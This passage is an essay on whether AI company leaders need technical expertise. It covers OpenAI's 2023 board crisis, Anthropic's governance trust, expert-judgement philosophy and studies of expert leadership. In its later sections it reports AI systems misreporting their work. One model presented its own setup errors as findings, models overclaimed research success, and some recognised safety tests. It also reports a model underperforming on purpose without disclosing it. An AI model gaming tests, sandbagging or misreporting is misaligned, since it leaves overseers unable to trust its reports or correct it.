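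A year later his job looked more like the job defenders of generalists describe. He gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on fundraising, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Whether that was wise depends largely on who took over the safety teams and how much authority they had.

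### Scientists who would rather not be in charge

Some scientists would agree that they should not run a company. Yann LeCun was the founding director of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, from 2013 to 2017 (Dartmouth, *Yann LeCun*). He told an interviewer that he "kind of hated being a director", and he does not think he is good at management (*Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*).

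LeCun was blunter over lunch with the Financial Times, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, where he said he was "pretty good at guessing what type of technology will work or not", but added, "I can't be a CEO." An eye for promising technology is much of what people hope for when they put a researcher in charge, and LeCun thinks he would be bad at the job even though he believes he has it. His investors do not seem to mind, since Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm were among the backers of his company, AMI Labs, as Oreskovic reported.

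LeBrun, however, is an engineer, and LeCun himself chose him as chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). A profile by Aleph lists degrees from two French engineering schools, the École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, and two earlier companies that worked on chatbots and language software. LeBrun also spent four years as FAIR's head of engineering. LeCun's choice is evidence that a good scientist may be the wrong person to manage a company, but it doesn't support the idea that the manager can do without a technical background.

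Critics also worry that scientist leaders will be too attached to their own research, and they can cite some of LeCun's remarks. Business Insider's *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* quotes him on his view that language models will not lead to superintelligence: "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong." He added that he was not wrong, and that his integrity as a scientist would not let him back down.

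That kind of stubbornness is often useful in a scientist, because some good ideas look hopeless for years and somebody has to keep working on them. It is riskier in a chief executive, because it can tie up most of a company's money and chips in one approach. A leader with no theory to defend may find it easier to abandon a project, as Altman did with Sora. But generalists can become just as attached to a product or a promise to investors, and a leader with no scientific views may follow whichever adviser spoke last.

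### Choosing whom to rely on

A leader who delegates the research still has to choose who will run it, and needs some way to tell a good researcher from a persuasive one. Supporters of generalist leaders can point to General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who picked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos. Not every leader will choose that well. If the leader cannot judge the candidates, someone else has to, and the leader must know whose judgement to trust.

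Anthropic's founders largely avoided this problem because they already knew one another. Daniela Amodei had known two of her co-founders for about 15 years, two of the others had once been roommates, and she had managed the whole group at OpenAI. She had seen their work and knew how they took criticism. She says that she and Dario can sometimes tell each other things that nobody else in the company feels able to say. An outsider would have to judge candidates by their reputations and by whom other researchers wanted to work for, and would struggle to know whom to believe if two eminent candidates gave opposite advice.

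Trust matters for the scientist as well. Management experts told Fore that a chief executive with few direct reports has more time for strategy but must place a great deal of trust in those leaders. Dario Amodei can leave the management of Anthropic to his sister partly because he has known her all her life, an advantage few companies could arrange on purpose.

Even defenders of generalists think a leader needs some knowledge of the technology. Daniela Amodei said that curiosity and a willingness to learn are what a start-up needs in every role "except for engineer", but she also learned how the engineers did their work. Her account suggests that a leader needs at least interactional expertise in machine learning and an accurate understanding of the limits of that expertise.

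Some of this knowledge concerns money. She told the students that AI companies have to buy computing power far in advance, so each purchase is a bet on how much they will need and whether they can pay for it. She said the industry "could absolutely be wrong". A leader who signs such a contract does not have to know how to program the chips, but should have a rough idea of what the extra computing power is likely to produce and how uncertain the researchers are about it.

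Safety decisions probably demand more technical knowledge from a leader. Daniela Amodei described Anthropic's decision to hold back a new class of model, Mythos, because people could have used it for cyber-attacks. Customers wanted it, and she found it uncomfortable to refuse them, but the company was not yet confident that the software repairs were finished. Specialists can estimate what an attacker could do with the model and how long the repairs will take. A literature graduate may be able to weigh those estimates against customers' wishes as well as a physicist can. But Amodei also said that AI companies do not fully understand how serious the risks are, so the leader has to know enough to ask how the specialists arrived at their estimates and what their tests could have missed.

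## The case that honesty and outside checks matter more than expertise

A leader can ask the right questions about a safety test and then ignore the answers or misrepresent them to the board. Some critics of AI companies therefore think arguing about who can code is a distraction. They would rather know whether a leader tells the truth, what the leader stands to gain, and who can overrule the leader.

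One argument for this view is that a company can make up for a chief executive's lack of knowledge more easily than for a lack of honesty. A good chief scientist can explain a training method the chief executive does not understand. Good advisers help much less when the chief executive misleads people, because the board often hears the advisers' views only through the chief executive.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

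OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that Altman was leaving as chief executive and director. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made its job harder. The board did not complain about his technical knowledge.

Four directors remained: Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They governed OpenAI through a non-profit whose duty was to its mission, and the three from outside the company held no shares in it. Formally, this was close to what supporters of outside checks would ask for.

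Altman was back four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that the staff revolted, investors pressed hard, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but OpenAI could not run without its staff and investors, who wanted him back. Sutskever's technical expertise did not help the board either, though he knew the science about as well as anyone alive.

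The allegations became more specific at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman because he was repeatedly dishonest with them and showed "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the technology chief who had briefly replaced Altman, said he was at times deceptive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest.

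Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reported that he called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification for it. He had been more apologetic in his April blog post, where he said he was not proud of his behavior in confrontations with the old board, according to Kotova.

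This evidence is much stronger than the reports about Altman's technical knowledge, which came from unnamed engineers. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all worked closely with him, and all four testified under oath that he had lied to or misled people. They do have personal stakes in the matter, though. Sutskever now runs a competitor, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned.

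Altman's explanation, that he avoids conflict, might account for some of what Murati described, since a person who hates arguments may tell each colleague what they want to hear. That would make him less blameworthy, but directors cannot oversee a company properly if they receive an inaccurate account, whatever the motive.

### Outside review of release decisions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, thinks the allegations bear directly on release decisions. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks readers to imagine a future model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapons attack, and asks whether they would want Altman "deciding, unilaterally, whether or not it is ok to release the model". Marcus would not, and he argues for outside review of such decisions. His argument does not assume that superintelligence is close, which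 he doubts.

Marcus starts from Altman's character, but the case for outside review would hold even if Altman were perfectly honest. When a company releases a dangerous model, it collects the revenue while people who aren't its customers bear much of the risk. Even an honest chief executive may expose those people to too much risk when under pressure from rivals. Dario Amodei has also expressed some unease, saying on a podcast that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

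The word "unilaterally" overstates Altman's formal power. He or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of OpenAI's non-profit can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI confirmed the committee's power in an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so it is not the outside review that Marcus wants.

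Many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that AI companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well they are governed. The agreement may not last. If OpenAI's structure makes its shares hard to sell, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement.

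### Applying the same test to scientists

Anyone who puts honesty and outside checks ahead of expertise has to hold leaders who know the science to the same standard. Five of Anthropic's seven founders came from research or engineering, and some people who worry about AI safety accuse them of speeding up the race they warn about.

The accusation goes back to their time at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao, in a book about the company, reports that he wanted to make the models bigger as fast as possible, but not release them immediately. He proposed training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when leading university laboratories considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but Altman and other leaders backed him. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders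 of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, formulas for how much a model improves as its makers scale it up. Critics say the paper encouraged competitors to scale up too.

Amodei's group had two main answers: somebody else would soon build such models anyway, and a careful team in the lead could use its head start to make them safe before release. Critics reply that Google invented the transformer, the design these models rely on, yet its executives declined to put their full resources behind language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. On that view, restraint at OpenAI might have delayed the race by several years. This can't be tested, but Google's hesitation makes it harder to believe that the race would have started just as soon without OpenAI.

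The founders' expertise is part of the complaint against them. They understood before most other researchers how much models would improve as they got bigger, which let them speed up AI development. Technical knowledge makes a leader more effective, but whether that is good for safety depends on the leader's goals and whether the plan is sound.

Financial incentives apply to scientists too. Amodei said on the podcast that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". That may well be true, but Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons to build more capable models quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI. In his interpretation, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails, and will slow down only if the whole industry does.

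The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). His figures imply a stake of about 1.4% each, worth roughly $20 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that the company expected, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the financial incentive but does not remove it, and a founder might also want a high share price to have more to give away.

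### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic divided control between its founders and a trust when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A holding company owned by the seven founders has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on everything shareholders decide except the election of most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can therefore decide very little, however many shares they buy.

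No founder controls the special share alone. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, Lichtenberg reports, and the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. These rules limit each founder's personal power. By contrast, Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

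The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. In early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules at the time. Amodei, his sister and the investors' director could therefore have outvoted all the trust's directors.

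The trust's power is also limited. Before the new share structure, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, Fortune reported in June. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can now overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them. OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 by revolting, whereas Anthropic's employees would apparently have a formal vote.

Even a secure trust would influence safety only indirectly. Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they act mainly by choosing directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Frazier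 called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic therefore still has to trust people, although it has spread that trust over more of them.

### What the people doing the checking need to know

Anthropic intends its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four who held seats in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. KSL reported that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of the six made a career in machine learning or AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body,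 not an AI safety body".

People with these backgrounds could probably spot a conflict of interest or notice that managers had changed their story. Narasimhan's company also has to convince regulators that its drugs are safe, which is useful experience for judging whether evidence is good enough. But they might not realise that a model had passed a test only because it recognised the test. They would have to rely on Anthropic's own staff, or find independent specialists and decide which of them to believe. A board that checks a leader's technical decisions therefore needs at least some members with interactional expertise, which a generalist chief executive also needs.

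OpenAI's non-profit has recruited people with deep technical expertise. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, is a professor of machine learning, and Christiano, who joined its board in September 2026, could question a safety researcher about almost any result. But Christiano also used to work at OpenAI, published early work on human feedback with Amodei, and later served as a trustee of Anthropic. Few people know enough to check these companies, and many of them have worked for one. Former colleagues may be too ready to trust each other, though Christiano's public warnings about an AI takeover suggest he is willing to say unwelcome things.

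OpenAI's outside directors also needed insiders in 2023. Toner testified that Sutskever was one starting point for Altman's dismissal, Global News reported. Without him, the outside directors might have taken much longer to learn what worried senior staff. A board seems to need some contact with technical staff that does not go through the chief executive.

An honest leader can still be mistaken. LeCun and Christiano both appear sincere in their opposing views on the danger from AI, but they cannot both be right. A chief executive who misreads a safety test and reports the wrong result in good faith has deceived nobody, so directors who look only for lies will miss the error. Candour lets other people examine the evidence, but at least one of them has to understand it well enough to find the mistake.

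## How a leader can judge technical advice, from people and from AI

When two specialists disagree about a safety test, a leader who cannot find the mistake has to decide which of them to believe. Plato raised a similar problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a harder version, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. A scientist can judge another scientist partly by comparing the other's answers with their own, but a novice has no answers to compare, or none they would trust, and so needs some other reason to believe one expert over the other.

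Few chief executives are complete novices about AI, but even one with a doctorate in machine learning is nearly a novice in some part of the work.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at when two experts disagree: their arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, how many other experts agree with each, and how other experts judge them (including through formal credentials). He had jurors and members of the public in mind. A company's leader has more power than a juror to demand evidence, but the people giving it are less independent.

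A novice cannot check much of what an expert argues, but can still see how the expert responds to objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the answers are right. Goldman warns against giving too much weight to speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too.

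This kind of evidence is probably more useful inside a company than outside it. A member of the public may only read a short press account of the dispute, while a chief executive can question both advisers together, ask for their data and, as Spolsky says Gates did, keep asking until one of them runs out of answers. This is less useful if staff are afraid to contradict a senior colleague in front of the boss. The leader also needs some knowledge of the subject to notice when a confident reply has missed the point.

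Counting heads is much less reliable. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add nothing to the evidence, even if the guru is usually right. To make this exact, suppose that expert X believes some claim, and a novice then learns that Y believes it too. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

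P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is one and the novice learns nothing from Y's agreement. This is true even if Y isn't a blind follower and agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether or not X is right.

Advisers at an AI company have often trained in the same laboratories and read the same test results, and the chief scientist may have hired most of them. Agreement among ten of them may therefore be little stronger evidence than the opinion of one. Goldman describes two ways a second adviser's opinion can add evidence. The second adviser can reach it by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can examine the first adviser's reasons and look for objections the first had not considered. A leader can ask for either, and can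 have advisers write down their conclusions before they hear anyone else's.

Credentials help the public ignore cranks, but they do little to help a leader choose between two senior researchers who both have excellent ones. They are more useful for spotting when an adviser is speaking outside their subject. In Field's survey, many machine-learning researchers did not know basic terms from safety research, which suggests that this may happen quite often.

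On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for reports sponsored by non-profit organisations. At an AI company, most senior advisers own shares and have colleagues waiting for the launch. Advisers on both sides of a dispute have this interest, so it doesn't help the leader decide whom to believe, but it is a reason to discount reassuring advice from anyone. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves more weight. However, a safety researcher may also have an interest in finding dangers, because the team's budget may depend on finding them.

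Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes check it without the expert's knowledge, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. In his example, an astronomer can predict now that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, and anyone on the street there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

A leader can check some technical advice within months, by seeing whether a data centre opened on time or whether a method that worked on a small model also worked on a large one. Advice about releasing dangerous models is much harder to check, because there are few such decisions and the models change between them. Nobody finds out whether a model the company held back would have done harm, and when a released model does no harm, the adviser who said it was safe may have been right or just lucky.

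Goldman concludes that novices' situation is often "daunting" but not hopeless. A company's leader seems to be in a similar position. Agreement and credentials lose much of their value as evidence inside a company, but arguments and small, checkable forecasts remain fairly useful. Unfortunately, arguments take the most understanding to use.

### How far understanding goes without practice

Collins and Evans (2015), the sociologists who named interactional expertise, argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that one person can acquire that understanding through conversation alone, without doing the work. They argue that a community, however, needs both practice and conversation to develop its understanding of a subject. Someone who spent long enough among cyclists could learn to say everything they say about riding a bicycle without being able to ride one.

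Collins and Evans hold that interactional expertise comes from long immersion among specialists, not from reading. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his claimed early detections of gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but an outsider who had only read the literature could not have known that, because the paper was in print like any other. Collins and Evans treat knowing which publications specialists take seriously as a minimum test of interactional expertise.

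Collins had spent years among the physicists of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. In 2000 he had a heated argument with its director, Barry Barish, over whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough to build the big detectors with confidence. Barish said that the prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, that the big detectors only had to match that level at a hundred times the length, and that the rest was engineering.

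Collins, who is not a physicist, asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need because they required more light. Barish said no. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could bring noise of its own. Barish answered "Of course," but he thought any such noise would be a technical problem that hard work could remove, not a fundamental one.

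A chief executive would want to ask a chief scientist the same sort of question if they say that a result on a small model will hold for a large one. Collins had found a difference between the small machine and the big one that the simple argument left out, but he was building on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. A leader who hears only from the chief scientist may never learn which questions to ask.

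The argument also leaves it unclear whether interactional expertise is enough to overrule a specialist. Collins and Evans say that this kind of understanding, gained through talk, can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. But Collins wrote of the dispute with Barish that "nothing turns on what I think", since Barish had to take responsibility for the decision. He thought that in nearly every such case, interactional expertise was not enough to base the decision on. A chief executive, unlike Collins, is responsible for the decision.

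This kind of expertise also takes a long time to acquire. Collins once answered questions well enough for judges to take him for a gravitational-wave physicist, but he had spent nearly ten years in the field, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans's strongest claim is that someone with this expertise could in principle talk as fluently as any practitioner, but they call it a "bold conjecture" that may be wrong. They also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make people think they understand it when they don't. That seems a real danger for an executive who learns about AI mainly from well-prepared briefings.

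### What managers of large physics projects bring from other fields

The directors of large physics projects have a job rather like an AI company leader's. As Collins and Sanders (2007) point out in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, these directors must make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists who do the research must accept and respect those decisions. From interviews with two directors, Collins and Sanders conclude that such managers rely on both interactional expertise and referred expertise, the experience they bring from another technical field.

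According to Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*, Gary Sanders earned a doctorate in high-energy physics in 1971, became project manager of LIGO and later managed the Thirty Meter Telescope. He knew from experience how physics experiments work, though he was not a specialist in gravitational waves or an astronomer by training.

*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of referred expertise, the expertise a manager brings from one field to another. The first is technical knowledge from the old field, which helps only if the manager has at least interactional expertise in the new one. The second is an understanding of scientists. For example, people who champion one approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that the alternatives will not work. A manager who has heard this many times knows when to discount it,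 and needs little knowledge of the new field to do so.

Musk's years with rocket engineers may well have taught him when a technical team is promising too much. Altman heard thousands of start-up founders make confident claims at Y Combinator, which may have taught him something similar, although founders are not scientists and he could judge them by their sales. Neither kind of experience would help a leader much in judging whether a model had recognised a safety test.

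Barish's account of LIGO supports the idea that a technical leader needs more than scientific expertise. He told CERN Courier (2020) that people were "going after each other" when he arrived in 1994. He began by moving out those unlikely to contribute constructively. The project had plenty of physics expertise but needed stronger engineering and project management. Sanders, also quoted in CERN Courier, believes that running large science facilities takes skills "not usually found in the repertoire of research scientists".

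This evidence is only suggestive. Two interviews can show how directors think they make decisions, but not how often they are right, and Sanders was writing about his own profession. He and Barish had also both been research physicists, and particle physics is much closer to gravitational-wave research than start-up investment, or even rocketry, is to machine learning.

### What it is worth to know whom to trust

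When advisers disagree, it helps a leader to know which adviser is better and to have a view of their own. A simple example shows roughly how much each helps.

Suppose a leader faces a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a model is safe, and each starts at even odds. Adviser A is right 85% of the time and adviser B 65%, whichever the true answer is, and they make their mistakes independently. There are four possibilities:

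- Both are right: 0.85 × 0.65 = 55.25%
- Only A is right: 0.85 × 0.35 = 29.75%
- Only B is right: 0.15 × 0.65 = 9.75%
- Both are wrong: 0.15 × 0.35 = 5.25%

They therefore disagree 39.5% of the time (29.75% + 9.75%), and A is right in 75.3% of those cases (29.75 ÷ 39.5).

A leader has two advisers who give the right answer together on 55.25% of questions and disagree on 39.5%. If the leader cannot tell which adviser is better, follows them when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree, the leader will be right on 55.25% plus half of 39.5%, or 75%. If the leader can also form an independent opinion that is right 70% of the time, and uses it to settle disagreements, the total rises to 55.25% plus 70% of 39.5%, or about 83%.

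A leader who knows only that A is better, and always follows A, is right 85% of the time. A leader whose own judgement is right 70% of the time has no reason to overrule A, even when B agrees with the leader. The odds in favour of A's answer are then 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, while the odds in favour of the other answer are 65/35 × 70/30, or about 4.3 to 1. The leader's judgement starts to help only when it is right more than 75.3% of the time, which is how often A is right when A and B disagree. At 80%, using it to settle those disagreements would raise the leader's overall accuracy to 87%.

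In this example, knowing which adviser to trust is worth slightly more than being a fairly good judge of the question. But the leader has to find out that A is better, and doing so from past results is slow. Even with such a large gap between the advisers, there is a 35% chance that A will not be ahead of B after five questions with known answers, and a 21% chance after ten. Few companies have made ten comparable release decisions with known outcomes. A leader who understands the subject may be able to identify the better adviser much sooner from their reasoning, so technical knowledge could matter mainly for choosing between advisers.

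The results change if the advisers share a bias. Suppose one question in ten has a catch that both miss, perhaps because they rely on the same test and the model has learned to recognise it. On the rest they err independently, and their overall records are still 85% and 65%, so A must be right on 94.4% of the remaining questions and B on 72.2%. Both are then right on 0.9 × 0.944 × 0.722 = 61.4% of all questions. Both are wrong on 11.4%, made up of the 10% with a catch and another 1.4% by coincidence. They disagree on the other 27.2%.

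| What the leader can do | Independent advisers | Advisers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell A from B | 75% | 75% |
| Cannot tell them apart, but breaks ties with a 70% judgement | 83% | 80% |
| Knows A is better | 85% | 85% |
| Knows A is better and has a 70% judgement | 85% | 85% |

The totals hardly change, but the leader should be less confident than before. The advisers now disagree less often, which makes them look more united, but they are wrong together more than twice as often. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, down from 91%. A alone is right 85% of the time, so B's agreement should not reassure the leader. Goldman's point about followers applies here, even though B is not following anyone.

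The calculations so far treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but most people would think it worse to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. A cautious leader could refuse to release a model if either adviser objects. With independent advisers, that rule would let through 5% of dangerous models instead of the 15% that A alone would miss, but it would also hold back 45% of safe ones instead of 15%. With the shared blind spot, it would let through 11% of dangerous models. Choosing between these rules requires judging how bad each mistake would be, not just how accurate the advisers are.

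### Writing code and checking work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so a leader's own ability to write code matters even less than it did. But somebody still has to check whether a program measured what its makers wanted to measure, and whether the conclusion follows from the result.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested how well models do its staff's work. The best models met 65% of the standards for a human employee. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

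A leader might catch this without writing any code, just by asking why so many runs had failed. But the leader would have to know that experiments can fail in this way, or employ someone who does and would speak up. People worry about a similar mistake in safety tests, where a model may appear unable to do something dangerous only because of how the testers set up the test.

Newer models have not removed the problem. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so a leader who chose an AI adviser by benchmark scores could easily choose badly. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble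 identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own report.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An executive who read only the models' summaries might greatly overrate the work.

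AI can do much better when its answers can be checked objectively. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The researchers had at most eight hours each, so the comparison may overstate the agents' advantage. More importantly, the study used public benchmarks to measure which methods worked. Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks could score partly because, on harder ones, people could misjudge the work and miss an AI agent's errors. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release is often one of those harder problems.

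AI agents can also check other agents' work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's. Maier concludes that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. A leader who cannot program could therefore have an agent rerun an adviser's analysis and report any differences, though this does not help much if the analysis runs without errors but answers the wrong question.

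Goldman's five kinds of evidence work rather differently when the adviser is an AI system. Nearly every answer is fluent, so fluency is an even worse guide than it is with people. Agreement may be very weak evidence, because copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. About two-thirds of the agents in Maier's example ran on Claude models. A company that asks its own model about its next one should also worry about bias, even if nobody intended any. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model can do worse work than it is capable of without disclosing it.

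A leader can test an AI adviser's track record more easily than a person's, because a company can give a model thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon. But these will mostly be questions that are easy to check, and a model that does well on them may still have poor judgement about whether to release a new system.

The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder for a non-specialist to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in the newest models are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. A generalist could catch an invented reference by looking it up. To catch a weak experiment in an otherwise expert report, a leader needs to know what a good experiment looks like or consult someone who has run a few.

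## What studies of expert and generalist leaders have found

Leaders who have run experiments may notice a weak one sooner, but that doesn't show that their organisations do better. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing universities, hospitals and sports teams, where there are many similar organisations and performance is measured. Much of this work comes from the management researcher Amanda Goodall and her co-authors, who usually find that leaders do better if they were once very good at the work they oversee. Other researchers have found a weaker advantage, or none.

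### The theory of expert leadership

Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, argues that organisations perform best under people who know the core business deeply and have excelled at it. The core business is the activity that brings in the most attention and income. In a hospital it is medicine, so doctors are the core workers, and a manager who has spent a whole career in hospital administration is a peripheral one. Goodall writes the theory as

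EL = f(IK, IE, LC)

where EL is expert leadership, IK is "inherent knowledge" (technical knowledge of the core business combined with high ability in it), IE is experience in the industry, and LC is leadership capabilities, which include management skills and personality. The formula is really a list, since it does not give the weight of each part or say whether more of one can make up for less of another. But Goodall puts knowledge first and sets the bar high. She proposes that a leader should be as skilled in the core activity as the top 10% of core workers. Daniela Amodei, who learned about neural networks by questioning her colleagues, would not come close.

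Goodall suggests several ways this knowledge could help. Experts may choose better strategies because they keep pursuing the priorities they learned as practitioners. She cites Barker and Mueller, who found that companies spent significantly more on research and development when the chief executive had an advanced science degree, while advanced training in business or law made no difference. Higher spending does not necessarily mean the money was spent well. Experts may also hire better people, because they recognise talent and are more willing to appoint people more able than themselves.

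Staff may also find experts more credible, and LeCun thought Wang lacked something similar at Meta. Experts may create better working conditions too, because they know what skilled people need and trust them with more freedom, whereas a generalist who cannot judge the work may rely on rules and monitoring. Goodall adds that experts may take a longer view because they care about the work for its own sake. Dario Amodei makes a similar claim about scientists, but Goodall presents the idea as a prediction for others to test.

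The claim about working conditions has some direct support, though from a study of ordinary supervisors rather than chief executives. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used surveys of American and British workers and found that a boss's technical competence predicted job satisfaction better than any other factor measured. When workers stayed in the same job and their supervisor's competence rose, their satisfaction tended to rise too. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because contented people end up with good bosses.

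The size of the effect depends on the measure. Among about 6,000 young Americans, those whose boss had risen through the company, founded it or owned it scored 0.047 points higher on a four-point scale of job satisfaction. Artz and colleagues call this substantial because being married made about as much difference, but it is only about 7% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. In the British survey, workers rated how well their supervisors knew the job, and those who were happy at work may well have given kinder ratings.

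Goodall says expert leaders must also be excellent managers, and warns that success in one field can make people overconfident in others.

### Universities and their departments

Goodall first studied universities and found that those higher in a world ranking tended to have presidents whose research other scholars had cited more often. Goodall's *Why it matters who leads research universities* considers the objection that universities like Harvard and Stanford become great first and can then attract and afford outstanding scholars. To answer it, she needed to see whether the scholars became presidents before their universities succeeded.

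Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, followed 55 British universities and their 157 presidents through the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001. In each assessment, expert panels graded each department's research. Goodall counted each president's citations and adjusted the counts for discipline, because a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She then tested whether the adjusted score predicted the change in the number of departments with top grades.

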